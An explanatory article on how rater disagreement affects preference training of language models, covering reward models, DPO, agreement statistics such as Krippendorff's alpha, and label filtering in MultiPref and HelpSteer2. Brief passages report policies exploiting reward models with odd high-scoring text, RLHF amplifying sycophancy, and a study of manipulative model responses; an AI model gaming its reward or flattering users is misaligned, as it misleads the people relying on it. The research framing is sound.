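# Rater disagreement and label reliability in preference training of language models

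## How preference labels train a model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards responses that people, or other models, judge to be better. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to do this by predicting the next token across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, which leaves it good at continuing a passage but bad at answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a large Meta model that had completed only this first stage. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it gave the right name and then continued with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

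Preference training uses preference labels, each a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. Raters can be people or models, and they often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a method that became standard. Two raters shown the same pair of responses chose the same one about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. How such disagreements affect the trained model depends on how training turns labels into behaviour.

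### From a choice to a score

Before using any preference labels, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning. They train the model further on next-token prediction, using example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the question's text.

Now suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. The model produces response A, four plain sentences, and response B, a numbered list of nine steps. A rater picks A. In the standard recipe that choice goes towards training a reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

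P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 5 and 4 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training compares this predicted chance with the rater's actual choice. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and moves the scores slightly further apart. A label for B gives a loss of 1.31 and moves them closer together, with a push nearly three times as strong. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them most, whether the rater was perceptive or clicked the wrong button.

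Over many labels, the gap between the two responses' scores settles where the predicted share of raters choosing A matches the observed share. If 73% of raters choose A, the gap is about 1, regardless of why the other 27% chose B. It would be the same whether every rater mildly preferred A but sometimes chose B, or 73% strongly preferred A and the rest strongly disliked it.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more labels per sitting by having raters rank four to nine responses at once. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are far from independent because they all come from one person at one sitting. When the team shuffled such pairs into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its examples) after a single pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together in one training step fixed the problem.

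### From scores to behaviour

The language model then practises against the reward model. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to find odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

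reward = score − β × log(new model's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

The average of the logarithm over responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

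The setting of β strongly affects how much of the raters' disagreement survives training. In the ideal case, the best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the tap example, A is ahead by 1. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either response. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of A are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the response that 27% of raters preferred. Real training stops short of this ideal and has far more than two responses to choose from, but the direction of the effect is general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with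 e^(score/β) among the starting model's own responses. By their account, optimization can enlarge only a tilt that the scores already have.

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without the compute needed to update the language model's weights. The language model writes N responses, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This also amplifies the reward model's biases. If one response in ten is a numbered list and the reward model always scores lists highest, then with 16 tries the user gets a list 81% of the time. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling, which builds the effect of the selection into the weights.

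Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above gives a response's score as β times the log of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the prompt term cancels. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the language model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses that DPO still has an implicit reward model and still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. He also notes that the probability of both responses often falls, with the rejected one's falling further. Some of the freed probability may go to responses that no rater saw.

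### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The company chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. A second group, hired without any screening, agreed with each other slightly more often (77%) than the screened contractors did.

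Other projects use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Users also supply labels when they pick the better of two chatbot answers or click a thumbs-up button. A growing share of labels comes from model judges, which are language models that do the rater's job. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a model's label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are biased but have little noise. He seems to understate the bias in human labels, since his book lists wordiness, flattery and the influence of a response's opening words among the biases to watch for in preference data.

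At those prices, most pairs get one label. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labelled comparisons as possible. A second label on an old pair costs as much as a first label on a new one, but only the new pair adds another comparison to the dataset. Teams often check agreement on a small sample that several people label instead. The OpenAI project behind *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) generally gave 5% of its tasks to ten labelers each. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets have either a single rater per item or one merged label, so the published data doesn't show where raters disagreed.

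Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels, rather than a single label, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every pair had one right answer and each labeler independently missed it 28% of the time, a vote of three would have reached 81%. The shortfall suggests that voting may not remove all of the disagreement. This evidence is weak, because some pairs are harder than others and the researchers themselves agreed with one another on just 73% of comparisons.

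### Why two labels differ

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to classify what goes wrong when people label data. Of the possible reasons why labels differ, four matter most for preference labels, and the dripping tap example can illustrate all four.

A rater may make a mistake, such as clicking B when she meant A, or skimming because she was tired. Two raters may also disagree without either being mistaken, because they differ in taste or values. For example, one may want a quick answer while the other wants every step spelled out.

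Judgments can also be unstable. A rater may have no view and choose only because the task requires it, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls a non-attitude. Or he may form a preference on the spot from whatever he happens to notice, and form a different one next week. Missing information makes this worse, and nobody told the raters what kind of tap it was.

Finally, raters may interpret the instructions differently. When told to pick the more helpful response, one rater may take "helpful" to mean complete and another may take it to mean easy to use. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from another kind of labelling. Two people can understand a sentence that begins "Berlin decided" identically and still disagree about whether to label Berlin a place or an organization, until the guidelines specify which label to use. Instructions can also change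 within a project. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could correctly label one pair in opposite ways.

These call for different remedies. Clearer instructions resolve differences in interpretation but not in taste. Asking the same rater again helps because a settled taste should produce the same label, while a slip or a non-attitude often won't. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a check reported in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. They also cite annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a flaw in the task.

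### Errors that produce no disagreement

In a variant of the tap example, step four of the long list has the reader take the tap apart before shutting off the water. None of the raters has ever repaired a tap, and nine steps look thorough, so they all pick B. The label is wrong even though the raters agree perfectly. This is shared bias, a tendency common to many raters to favour some feature of a response.

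*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, trained models to summarize text using labels bought from Scale AI. Stiennon and colleagues report that those labelers liked summaries copied from the source, and that the trained model copied heavily. The researchers found the mismatch by comparing the labels with their own judgments. The 2019 paper warned against having the same pool of raters grade the finished model, since a good grade shows only that the model fits the raters, not that the raters were measuring the right thing.

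Instructions can also give raters a shared bias. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. The finished model hedged about what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the raters followed that instruction.

Random noise is label error that favours no kind of response, and it tends to cancel out. If 90% of attentive raters would choose response A over response B, and one label in five is flipped at random, A's share drops to 74% and the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1. A still leads, and more labels make that order more certain. A bias that raters share can reverse the order. If A deserves a lead of 0.5 but a common fondness for lists adds 1 to B's score, B wins 62% of the labels, and collecting ten times as many would only give a more precise estimate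 of the biased gap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

Causes of disagreement do not divide neatly into random and systematic ones. A misclick is random, but a tired rater who falls back on picking the longer response makes errors that all favor longer responses. Differences in taste are consistent within each person, and whether they balance out across the pool depends on whom the developer hired.

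An agreement rate alone does not show whether raters disagree because of mistakes or taste, or how their disagreement will affect the trained model. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time. They would agree that often if every pair of responses had a right answer and each rater independently missed it 16% of the time. They would also agree that often if they made no mistakes but were evenly split by taste on 55% of pairs. In the first case, more labels bring out the right answer. In the second, those pairs have no right answer, and the scores will drift towards whichever taste is slightly more common among the hired raters. If all the raters strongly preferred long lists, the agreement rate might well rise.

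## Measuring agreement between raters

Papers on preference labels borrow statistics for measuring agreement from content analysis, often with little explanation. Researchers in that field debated rater disagreement decades before anyone trained a language model on preferences. They hire people to sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories, and need to show that other people would have sorted the same material in much the same way.

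Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy. Labels are stable if the same person gives them again. They are replicable if different people, working independently with the same written instructions, produce the same labels. They are accurate if they match a trusted standard. He prefers to measure replicability because trusted standards rarely exist. They are also rare in preference labelling, because developers rely on raters to find out which response is better.

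Krippendorff warns that agreement comes out too high, and so overstates replicability, when a project recruits close acquaintances as raters, lets them discuss the instructions, or trains them without documenting how. OpenAI's screening of its InstructGPT contractors could have had a similar effect, though there is no sign of it in their agreement rate.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50. They disagree on the other 30, so percent agreement is 70%.

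Whether 70% agreement is good depends on how often the raters would agree by chance. Two raters guessing evenly agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when some categories are more common than others. If 95% of utterances are statements and both raters assign labels at random in that proportion, they agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

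Content analysts therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa both use this formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Scott's pi pools the two raters' labels. In the example, one rater chose "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so 35% of the pooled labels are statements. Chance agreement is therefore 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and pi is 0.34. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.35.

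That small difference means kappa can be higher when raters disagree systematically. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 preference pairs, 35 times on the left response and 35 times on the right. If their 30 disagreements split evenly in both directions, pi and kappa are both 0.40. If the first rater chose left and the second chose right in all 30, pi stays at 0.40 but kappa rises to 0.45, because kappa counts the raters' different habits as part of chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject kappa as a measure of data reliability partly for this reason. When projects shuffle which response appears on the left, each rater usually chooses left about half the time, so pi and kappa are nearly equal.

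Some projects ask how much better one response is, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Plain kappa treats every mismatch on such a scale as equally bad. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

With the common quadratic weights, a gap of one step counts 1, a gap of two steps counts 4 and a gap of four steps counts 16. These weights suit ratings better than choices. A disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" spans two steps, as does one between "A much better" and "about the same". Both count 4, but only in the first would the two labels push training in opposite directions.

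### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha equals Scott's pi when there are two raters, unordered categories and plenty of data, but it also handles any number of raters, graded scales and missing labels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for crowdsourced data, where some people label far more items than others and most people skip most items.

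Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small example. Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1, and they match on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0s and 6 are 1s. Two of those labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Meg and Owen's labels differ on 0.4 of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, which means their agreement is barely better than chance.

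With more than two raters, Krippendorff's alpha compares every pair of labels on the same item. Items with only one label have no pairs and are excluded, so an alpha reported for a preference dataset usually describes only the small sample of items with more than one label.

For graded labels, alpha weights each disagreement by a squared distance, much as weighted kappa does. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people judge from 40 newspaper articles how a political challenger was doing, on four levels from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if the levels are treated as unrelated categories but 0.76 if they are treated as ordered, because most disagreements were only one level apart.

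Krippendorff customarily advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. Estimates of alpha are themselves uncertain. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the newspaper labels and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81, and a probability of about 95% that the true alpha was under 0.80. They also argue that data people want to rely on should be judged by whether the remaining disagreement is small enough to tolerate, rather than by whether agreement is better than chance.

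Other authors use more lenient scales. The guide to the statistical software *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) calls values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", though it notes that a suitable threshold may depend on context. A paper can therefore describe an alpha of 0.25 as fair agreement, although by Krippendorff's custom that value is too low for even a tentative conclusion.

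### Rare categories and Gwet's alternative

Chance correction can produce surprisingly low values when one category dominates. If two raters again label 100 utterances and each marks five as requests, with no overlap, they agree only on the 90 that both mark as statements. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so pi and kappa are both about −0.05.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this by using a different estimate of chance agreement in the same general formula. For two categories, Gwet's chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of labels in one category. It shrinks as the labels concentrate in one category, whereas the chance agreement in pi grows. For the 100 utterances, Gwet's chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

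The same labels therefore score −0.05 or 0.89, depending on the statistic. The AC1 of 0.89 reflects the raters' agreement on most utterances. But they never agreed that an utterance was a request, so −0.05 is the more useful figure for studying requests.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies protests by users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two people checked 1,482 posts for ten themes, several of them rare. Average agreement was 94.9% and average AC1 was 0.93, but alpha and kappa were both about 0.51. The paper uses AC1 as its main measure, but for the rarest themes, AC1 mostly reflects agreement that a theme is absent.

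Statisticians still disagree about how to estimate chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that the usual method treats every label as if a rater had assigned it at random, and the reply from Kraemer and colleagues that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items hardly vary. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* is closer to Gwet's view. It argues that the popular coefficients assume raters guess on purpose and as much as possible, while real raters guess reluctantly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas, but also Vach and Gerke's warning that switching to AC1 changes what the coefficient estimates.

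This argument mostly doesn't apply to two-way preference labels. If the two responses appear in random order, each position should win about half the time. When q is 0.5, chance agreement is 0.5 under Gwet's coefficient and under the others.

### Two responses in random order

When chance agreement is one half, alpha depends only on p, the probability that two raters choose the same response:

alpha = 1 − (1 − p) / 0.5 = 2p − 1

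*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) describes a dataset for testing model judges. Each item is a pair of records of an AI customer-service agent handling a request. Hidden instructions told the agent to do better in one record than in the other on friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. To check the dataset, six people at the authors' company judged 150 pairs in two panels of three, with 75 pairs for each panel. The order was random and nobody could declare a tie.

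All three raters agreed on 77 pairs, and 73 pairs split 2–1. Three raters make three comparisons per pair. A unanimous pair has three matches and a split pair has one, so

p = (77 × 3 + 73 × 1) / (150 × 3) = 304 / 450 = 0.676

The formula then gives an alpha of 0.35, which matches the 0.350 that Chang and colleagues report (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). The mean of the pairwise kappas is also 0.35. The raters were unanimous on 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had flipped coins.

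Agreement varied widely around the average. The first panel reached an alpha of 0.451 and the second only 0.240. The two most similar raters agreed on 81% of pairs, and the two least similar on 56%. For the second panel, the shortcut gives 0.253 instead of the reported 0.240. A 57–43 split between the two positions would account for the gap, so the shortcut remains fairly accurate when the split is mildly uneven.

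Krippendorff's alpha can be misleading when preference labels are coded by whether they match an earlier choice instead of by the position of the preferred response. Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a researcher who collects new labels might code each one by whether it sides with the stored choice. If new raters side with it 80% of the time, chance agreement is calculated as 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters who agree on 68% of pairs then get an alpha of zero. Coding the same labels by position would give 0.36 if the raters chose each position equally often, because chance agreement would be 0.5. If every label in a file reads "chosen", alpha is undefined because there is only one category.

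*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect. Raters ranked three responses to the same question by how manipulative they were. One was an ordinary answer and another came from a model instructed to manipulate. Raters ranked the manipulative response as more manipulative than the ordinary one 72% of the time, and two raters agreed about that comparison 59% of the time. Because the comparisons were coded by the responses' roles, chance agreement was 60% and alpha was near zero. Coding by position would have given an alpha of about 0.18. Alpha for the full ranking, which treats the ranks as ordered, was 0.20.

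The safe method is to randomly label the responses in each pair A and B, keep those labels the same for every rater, and record which label each rater chose. Recording only the chosen response's position on the screen is not always enough, because some studies shuffle the order separately for each rater.

The shortcut 2p − 1 also fails when raters can call ties. If they call 20% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36. Agreement of 65% then gives an alpha of 0.45, whereas 2p − 1 would give 0.30. Dropping the tied pairs restores two categories but leaves a set that is easier to agree on. A better option is to keep the ties and use a weighted coefficient that places them halfway between A and B. Graded preferences need weights for the same reason, and HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded ratings, reports a weighted kappa.

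### From alpha to an error rate

Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each rater independently picks the wrong response at rate e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p = (1 − e)² + e²

Putting this into 2p − 1 gives

alpha = (1 − 2e)²

For the PADMÉ panels, an alpha of 0.35 implies an individual error rate e of about 0.20. The majority vote of three raters is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 11%. With five raters, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. By the same relation between alpha and e, Krippendorff's thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800 correspond to individual error rates of about 9% and 5%.

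These numbers depend on assumptions, one of which is that all pairs are equally hard. In PADMÉ they clearly were not. On the 41 pairs where all three raters said they were certain, alpha was 0.545, which implies an error rate of 13%. On the other 109 it was 0.270, which implies 24%. Uneven difficulty makes voting less useful than the average suggests. If raters err 10% of the time on half the pairs and 38% on the other half, alpha is still 0.35, but a majority of three is wrong 18% of the time.

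A bigger assumption is that each pair has a right answer. Differences in taste could produce the same alpha, just as they could account for InstructGPT's 73% agreement. If raters made no mistakes but split evenly by taste on 65% of pairs, alpha would again be 0.35. A majority vote of three raters would still produce a winner for each of those pairs, but the winner would depend on which three raters voted.

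The PADMÉ votes can't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. With three raters and two options, a pair is either unanimous or split 2–1, and a single error rate can account for the share of unanimous pairs. Larger panels would help. If ten people each erred 20% of the time, most pairs would get votes near 8–2, whereas divided tastes would produce clusters at 10–0 and around 5–5.

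### Agreement on the wrong answer

The error-rate formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. When they don't, alpha measures how far each rater strays from what the group has in common, and the group can be wrong. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and tell the same false story. Labels are reliable if they are consistent and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, so the raters who all picked the faulty tap instructions gave reliable labels that were not valid.

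Suppose raters stray from their shared view 20% of the time, and the shared view is itself wrong on 15% of pairs, perhaps because everyone likes confident answers. Alpha is still 0.35, but each rater is wrong 29% of the time. A majority of three is wrong 23% of the time, compared with 11% if the shared view were always right. Adding more raters can reduce the majority's error rate only to 15%.

Raters can reach a positive alpha even while ignoring most of what they read. If they picked the longer response 72% of the time and their choices were otherwise random, e would be 0.28 and the formula would give an alpha of 0.19. Something close to this happened with the manipulation rankings. Eshuijs and colleagues simulated three raters with the same 72% tendency on every question, and the simulation reproduced the share of majority votes they had observed. The tendency was in the intended direction,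 so the average result still supports the experiment, but it provides little information about any single question.

Detecting shared errors requires evidence from outside the panel. PADMÉ provides some, because Chang and colleagues know which record in each pair came from the better instructions. The human majority chose that record, the intended answer, on 73% of pairs. If the instructions had always worked, the majority would have been wrong 27% of the time, far above the 11% estimated from alpha. But the instructions sometimes failed. One model used as a filter rejected 36 of the 150 pairs, and the human majority matched the intended answer on just 39% of those. If the majority really erred 11% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the failed instructions, about 20% of the intended answers would have to be wrong. Both explanations fit the 73% figure, so the check is useful but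 does not show whether the raters or the instructions were at fault.

### Agreement figures in published work

The early papers on preference training, including OpenAI's on summarization and InstructGPT, reported agreement as raw percentages. For Anthropic's 2022 helpful-harmless dataset, the company's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 used AC2, the graded form of AC1, for raters comparing chatbots on a seven-point scale. It reported values from 0.37 to 0.55, which were lower when the two chatbots were closely matched. As *PrivDev* (2026) explains, AC2 adds quadratic weights to Gwet's formula, so nobody can convert those values without knowing how raters used the scale.

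de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, went back to the helpful-harmless data and collected new labels. They took 1,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and had three people judge each one, using 300 native English speakers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The text was blurred until a rater moved the mouse over it, which recorded what each person read and for how long. Alpha was 0.25. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time, slightly less often than the 62.5% that an alpha of 0.25 implies for two of the new raters.

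| Labels | Who was compared | Reported | Alpha | Error rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% | about 0.46 | 16% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Screened raters | 73% | about 0.46 | 16% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Unscreened raters | 77% | about 0.54 | 13% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless (2022) | Researchers with crowd workers | 63% | about 0.26 | 25% |
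| Llama 2 (2023) | Three raters, seven-point scale | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | no conversion | – |
| de Langis and colleagues (2025) | Three crowd workers per pair | alpha | 0.25 | 25% |
| Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) | Three crowd workers, ranking three responses | alpha | 0.20 | – |
| Chang and colleagues (2026) | Three technical staff per pair | 67.6% and alpha | 0.35 | 20% |

The figures up to 2023 describe responses from models much weaker than current ones, and the conversions assume balanced two-way choices with few ties. The helpful-harmless conversion is the least exact, because it treats researchers and crowd workers as interchangeable. The table can't show whether raters have improved, because agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. Still, none of the values in the alpha column reaches 0.667.

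Careless reading does not seem to explain the low agreement in the mouse-tracking study. Pairs of raters who disagreed looked at almost the same share of the words as pairs who agreed (57% against 58%), and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Raters who disagreed also went back and forth between the two responses more often, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision. Raters who agreed more often returned to a section they had already read. These are correlations, and the blurred text makes reading unnatural, but the results fit response pairs that are hard to judge or that divide opinion better than they fit careless raters.

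The same recordings suggest a bias that measuring agreement can't reveal. Raters often decided before reaching the end of a response, and they skipped more words in the response they went on to reject. If a serious mistake tends to come late in a response, several raters could all miss it and still agree.

### Should training data meet the thresholds?

Krippendorff's thresholds are for researchers who draw conclusions from labelled data, for example that newspapers treated a challenger as a likely loser. If another team of raters would have labelled the articles differently, the conclusion may reflect the raters rather than the newspapers. Preference training can have the same problem. An alpha of 0.35 may mean that raters understood "helpful" in several ways, in which case the reward model learns a blend of these meanings that nobody chose, and a new pool of raters might produce a different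 blend.

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so random errors matter less than they would if each label were used on its own. InstructGPT's labels had a converted alpha of about 0.46, well below the lower threshold, but they were good enough to train a widely copied model.

Alpha also describes the reliability of a single rater's label, which is lower than that of an average over several raters. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k raters as k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha). With an alpha of 0.35, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.62, and the average of eight has 0.81. Most projects don't collect eight labels per pair, but training has a similar effect when it pools labels from many pairs that differ in the same way. This pooling reduces only the random part of the disagreement, so the model can still learn a bias that raters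 share.

Requiring an alpha of 0.800 for training data could also do harm. The easiest ways to raise alpha are to discard the hard pairs or give raters a simple rule. If raters always followed an instruction to choose the longer response, alpha would be near 1, but their labels would train a model to be needlessly wordy. Where people disagree because their tastes differ, high agreement may only mean that the developer hired similar people. A low alpha in training data is therefore a good reason to find out why raters disagree, but not to discard the labels.

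The thresholds make more sense for test labels, which are treated as the correct answers. Chang and colleagues used their dataset to grade 25 language models as judges. The best model matched the intended answers on 85.1% of pairs. On the checked pairs that remained after filtering, the intended answers matched the human majority 84.6% of the time. A model that scored 90% might have better judgment, or might only be better at reproducing answers that people would reject.

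## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: what raters disagree about

Public preference datasets rarely show where raters disagreed, because their makers have usually dealt with the disagreement before release. The simplest way to do this is to collect only one label per pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of raters, had to leave out PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, because no two of its raters judged the same item.

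Projects that collect several labels per pair need a rule for combining them into one, such as a majority vote or an average. They can also drop tied pairs, pairs whose raters disagree widely, or raters who often disagree with the others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make these choices in very different ways, and that their technical reports often give only partial reasons for them or none.

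MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. The official merged label is a majority vote, but four people can split evenly, and *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. The experts' "majority view" therefore often depends on how a researcher breaks ties. The study ranked six language models by each group's votes. Breaking ties in favour of response A cut the rank correlation between the two groups to 0.467. Breaking them in favour of B did not cause a similar drop, because the labels already leaned towards B by 1.78 to 1.

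### How HelpSteer2 removes disagreement

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored responses for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

HelpSteer2's weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, kept only the three labels that agreed most with each other, and removed labels from raters they considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the pairs whose remaining scores differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples, raised it to 0.791. The released dataset excludes about half of the original labels.

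Clearer guidelines may well have made the raters more consistent, so part of that rise could be real. A follow-up dataset shows the effect of selection alone. The HelpSteer2 raters had also compared the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero because NVIDIA wanted to discourage neutral answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for these raw labels.

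They again kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The team then averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero. This raised kappa to 0.878 without any relabelling and left 7,118 pairs.

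### Why filtering raises kappa

If five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will choose the same response. If the project keeps the three labels that agree most, every pair has three identical labels and kappa is 1, although the labels contain no information about the responses.

Real raters agree much more than random ones would, and most HelpSteer2 pairs had fewer than five raters. The share of pairs discarded is a better measure of how much more they agree than the kappa of the pairs that are left. If three raters chose at random among the six options in HelpSteer2-Preference, dropping every pair whose ratings spanned more than two points would raise their weighted kappa from zero to about 0.8. The rule would also discard 72% of their pairs, compared with the 10% that NVIDIA lost.

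The last step, dropping zeros, removes every remaining pair on which the three raters disagreed about which response was better. The scale skips from −1 to 1, so two labels that favor different responses are at least two points apart. Three labels that span at most two points can therefore disagree about the winner only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s, and the average of such a mix always rounds to zero. The kappa of 0.878 is thus computed on labels that can differ only in how much better the winner is. Even if the raters had chosen that strength at random, kappa would have been around 0.8.

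Filtering for agreement probably leaves easier pairs, so new raters would agree on them more often than on the full set, though the raters themselves would be no more reliable. They would still agree less often than the kept labels do, because some of the original agreement was luck and the filter selected for it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same steps on a larger scale. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged pairs on general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks, and specialists judged all but the general ones. The team dropped any pair that at least one rater had marked as having no valid response, kept the three closest labels for each remaining pair, and dropped pairs whose three labels spanned more than two points. The 40,476 pairs left have a weighted kappa of 0.890, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual pairs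 to 0.897 for programming pairs.

Wang and colleagues attribute their kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but they calculated it after filtering, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed. They compare it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset. The new figure includes pairs whose ratings average zero, while the earlier one excludes them, so the fairer comparison is probably with 0.843, the earlier figure with those pairs included. NVIDIA released the zero pairs this time, though it didn't use them to train its reward models.

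### The labels before filtering

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with help from the datasets' creators, and released them. The HelpSteer2 release includes the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped, bringing the total to about 12,000 pairs.

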